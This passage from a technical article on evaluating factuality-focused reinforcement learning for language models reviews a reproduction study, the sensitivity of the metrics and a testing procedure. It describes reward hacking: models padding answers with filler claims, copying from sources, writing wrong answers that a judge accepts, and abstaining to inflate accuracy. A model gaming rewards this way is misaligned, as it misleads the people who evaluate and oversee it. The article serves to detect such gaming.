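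FactGRPO's reward counts every supported claim, including filler, and an answer loses at most 0.1 for ignoring the question. In the run with the full reward, answers with more filler still tended to get higher rewards.

Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but the reward may not have caused them, because the share was between 36% and 46% for all the models that wrote long answers. FactGRPO's biographies averaged about 1.1 filler claims, down from 1.4 before training. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for factual text, the average rose from 4.0 to 4.4. The study shows that a model could exploit this reward, but gives only weak evidence that FactGRPO learned to.

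Another easy check is to score every model's answers with every method's reward, as Amatya and colleagues did. They found that FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than those of the model trained with FLAME. If a reward doesn't give higher scores to the model trained on it, either training failed to optimise the reward or the reward doesn't apply to the test prompts.

### How much the scores depend on the method of measurement

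Several choices in the evaluation changed the scores more than training did:

| Change in the evaluation | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims as supported | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1 on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
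| Leave out answers with no claims instead of scoring them zero | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10% to 78% |
| Use a different judge for short answers | Up to a third of TruthfulQA grades change |

Applying a relevance filter or changing the evidence source can also alter how the models rank. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO had the highest precision before filtering, 62.4% against 61.8% for the untrained model, but fell below the untrained model after filtering, with 47.1% against 49.1%. On biographies, switching from web search to Wikipedia moved FactGRPO and FLAME from below the untrained model to above it. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, so many true claims about these people probably aren't in their Wikipedia articles.

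The extraction step adds random variation. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Among the claims they agreed on, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Both researchers judged that the evidence supported the rest of the rejected claims, which suggests that VeriScore is too strict. If those rates held for all biographies, the untrained model's precision would be about 57% rather than the measured 35%. This correction is rough, because the sample over-represented some kinds of claims and the ones both researchers agreed on were probably easier to judge.

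The two annotators agreed on 78% of claims, so some of the uncertainty comes from the claims themselves. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) found weaker agreement between VeriScore and people on scientific topics, at 69% with a kappa of 0.27. In the arts and humanities, its annotators agreed on what was factual barely more often than by chance.

### What the reproduction leaves open

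The result for FactGRPO is weak evidence against the original method. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and the average reward rose only slightly, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. This run therefore can't show what happens when a model fully optimises that reward.

The reproduction of FactGRPO also trained a small adapter, a set of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the whole model on 40 GPUs. The adapter's size is probably not the problem. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, even very small adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics, but they needed a learning rate about ten times as high. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep the rate for full training by mistake, and the reproduction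 used the original rate of 0.000001. Its training may therefore have amounted to much less than a tenth of the published training.

Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once. Their significance tests account for the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs, which can be large. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained question-answering models with five random seeds and found standard deviations of up to one point on tests with thousands of questions and two to three points on a test with 125. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of the same adapter training scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. A two-point difference from a single run is therefore weak evidence, both in a reproduction and in the original paper.

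The study undermines some specific claims. KnowRL's higher accuracy on SimpleQA doesn't mean the model answers more questions correctly, and FAITH, at least without its retrieval stage, is unsuitable for long answers. FLAME's claim to preserve helpfulness now needs better support. The study also shows that these methods don't give reliable gains on a small budget, which matters to most developers, but it doesn't refute FactGRPO at its published scale.

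Amatya and colleagues contacted all five teams about differences between their papers and their code. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time of writing, and it supplied some missing data. None of the teams appears to have published a response by early December 2026.

### Other independent comparisons

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a variant of the three-part reward on two other models. They replaced factual precision with a score of 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise, and set the weights for detail and relevance to 0.1. They compared it with a reward for support alone and with their own reward,

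0.5 · support + 0.4 · checklist coverage + 0.1 · relevance.

The checklist for each question covers the information a good answer should contain. The last column shows results on CL-bench, which tests models on tasks unlike those in the training data.

| Model | Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% |
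| | Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% |
| | Three-part variant | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% |
| | With checklist | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 6.4% |
| | Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.7% |
| | Three-part variant | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.5% |
| | With checklist | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 9.5% |

Unlike the short FactGRPO run, the three-part variant clearly changed both models. More of their answers were fully supported, but the answers covered less of what the questions called for. The DeepSeek model lost more than half its score on CL-bench. Qwen3-4B's answers became more detailed while their coverage fell, so the extra claims were often not the ones the question needed. The variant's all-or-nothing support score makes it a harsher reward than the original. The checklist reward has an advantage on coverage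 because coverage is what it trains the model to improve. Its gain on CL-bench is more convincing, although that test also uses checklists for grading.

The models that Chen and colleagues trained with VeriScore alone also scored better on a different checker. For example, the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies fell from 81.9% to 61.1%. Rewards that count supported claims can therefore improve accuracy as measured by more than one checker, though general quality again declined.

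### A procedure for testing the model

The untrained model's published score is an unreliable baseline. The same Llama model had a biography precision of 25.9% in the original FactGRPO study and 35.8% in the reproduction, which used more prompts and new searches. A designer should score the trained and untrained models on the same prompts, with the same settings and at about the same time. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does this for general benchmarks, reporting its own scores for the untrained model beside the published ones. Small tests also need several runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that changing only the random seed during testing gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on mathematics tests, some with as few as 30 problems.

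The evaluator should differ from the one used in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore with different language models in training and testing, and replaced the small training judge with GPT-4o for testing. Changing the models helps detect a policy that exploits one model's mistakes, but it can't detect filler, because both versions of VeriScore count filler as supported. A stronger test also changes the source of evidence or the scoring method.

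No single number is enough, so a designer should report these together for both models:

- Total claims and relevant supported claims per answer
- Precision with and without the relevance filter, since the filter also removes some useful claims
- The shares of short questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined
- The win rate against the untrained model

Evaluations of answers based on retrieved documents should also measure copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that models can raise their faithfulness rewards by copying from their sources, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere.

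Next, the designer should retest unrelated skills, including open-ended conversation, because mathematics and coding scores can hold steady while other skills get worse. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore, the model's score barely changed on a school mathematics test (92.8 to 92.2) and a coding test (83.5 to 83.4). Its score on Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares answers to difficult requests, fell from 18.7 to 14.9.

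The last step is for people to check a sample by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to use such labels to correct an automatic score. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts, a the share of right answers it accepts and b the share of wrong answers it rejects. The estimated true share of right answers is

(p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

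Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of the untrained model's answers and 66% of the trained model's, correcting for its errors gives scores of 50% and 60%. But training may have taught the model to write wrong answers that this judge accepts. If the judge now rejects only 60% of the trained model's wrong answers, that model's corrected score is 52%, and the gain shrinks from 10 points to 2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model. People should therefore label answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

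The labelled sample has to be fairly large. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if it contains 100 right and 100 wrong answers from one model, a corrected score of 50% is uncertain by about nine points either way, even with unlimited test questions. Confirming a ten-point difference between two models would take more than 300 labels per model. A smaller sample can still show what kinds of error the automatic evaluator makes.

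### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Precision rises and answers get shorter | The model dropped false claims, or it now says very little | Count relevant supported claims per answer. A steady number means it mostly dropped errors. |
| Precision and detail rise but the win rate falls | Filler, or a judge that dislikes the new style | Apply the relevance filter, then have people compare some answers. |
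| Accuracy on attempted questions rises | Better answers, or more abstention | Count right answers as a share of all questions. |
| More right answers on short questions | More knowledge, or more guessing | Count wrong answers and abstentions too. |
| The training reward rises but an independent score doesn't | Reward hacking, or evaluators that use different evidence | Have people label answers on which the two evaluators disagree. |
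| The reward hardly moves | Too little training, a learning rate that is too low, or equal rewards within groups | Measure the spread of rewards within groups, then try a higher rate and a longer run. |
| Faithfulness to sources rises sharply | Better use of the sources, or copying | Measure how much text the answers share with the sources. |
| Answers to unfamiliar requests become very short or oddly formatted | Narrow supervised data, or a reward that doesn't suit those requests | Test the model after each training stage. |
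| A small gain disappears in a second test | Chance, or a score that depends on one setting | Repeat training with other seeds, then vary K, the judge and the evidence on the same answers. |
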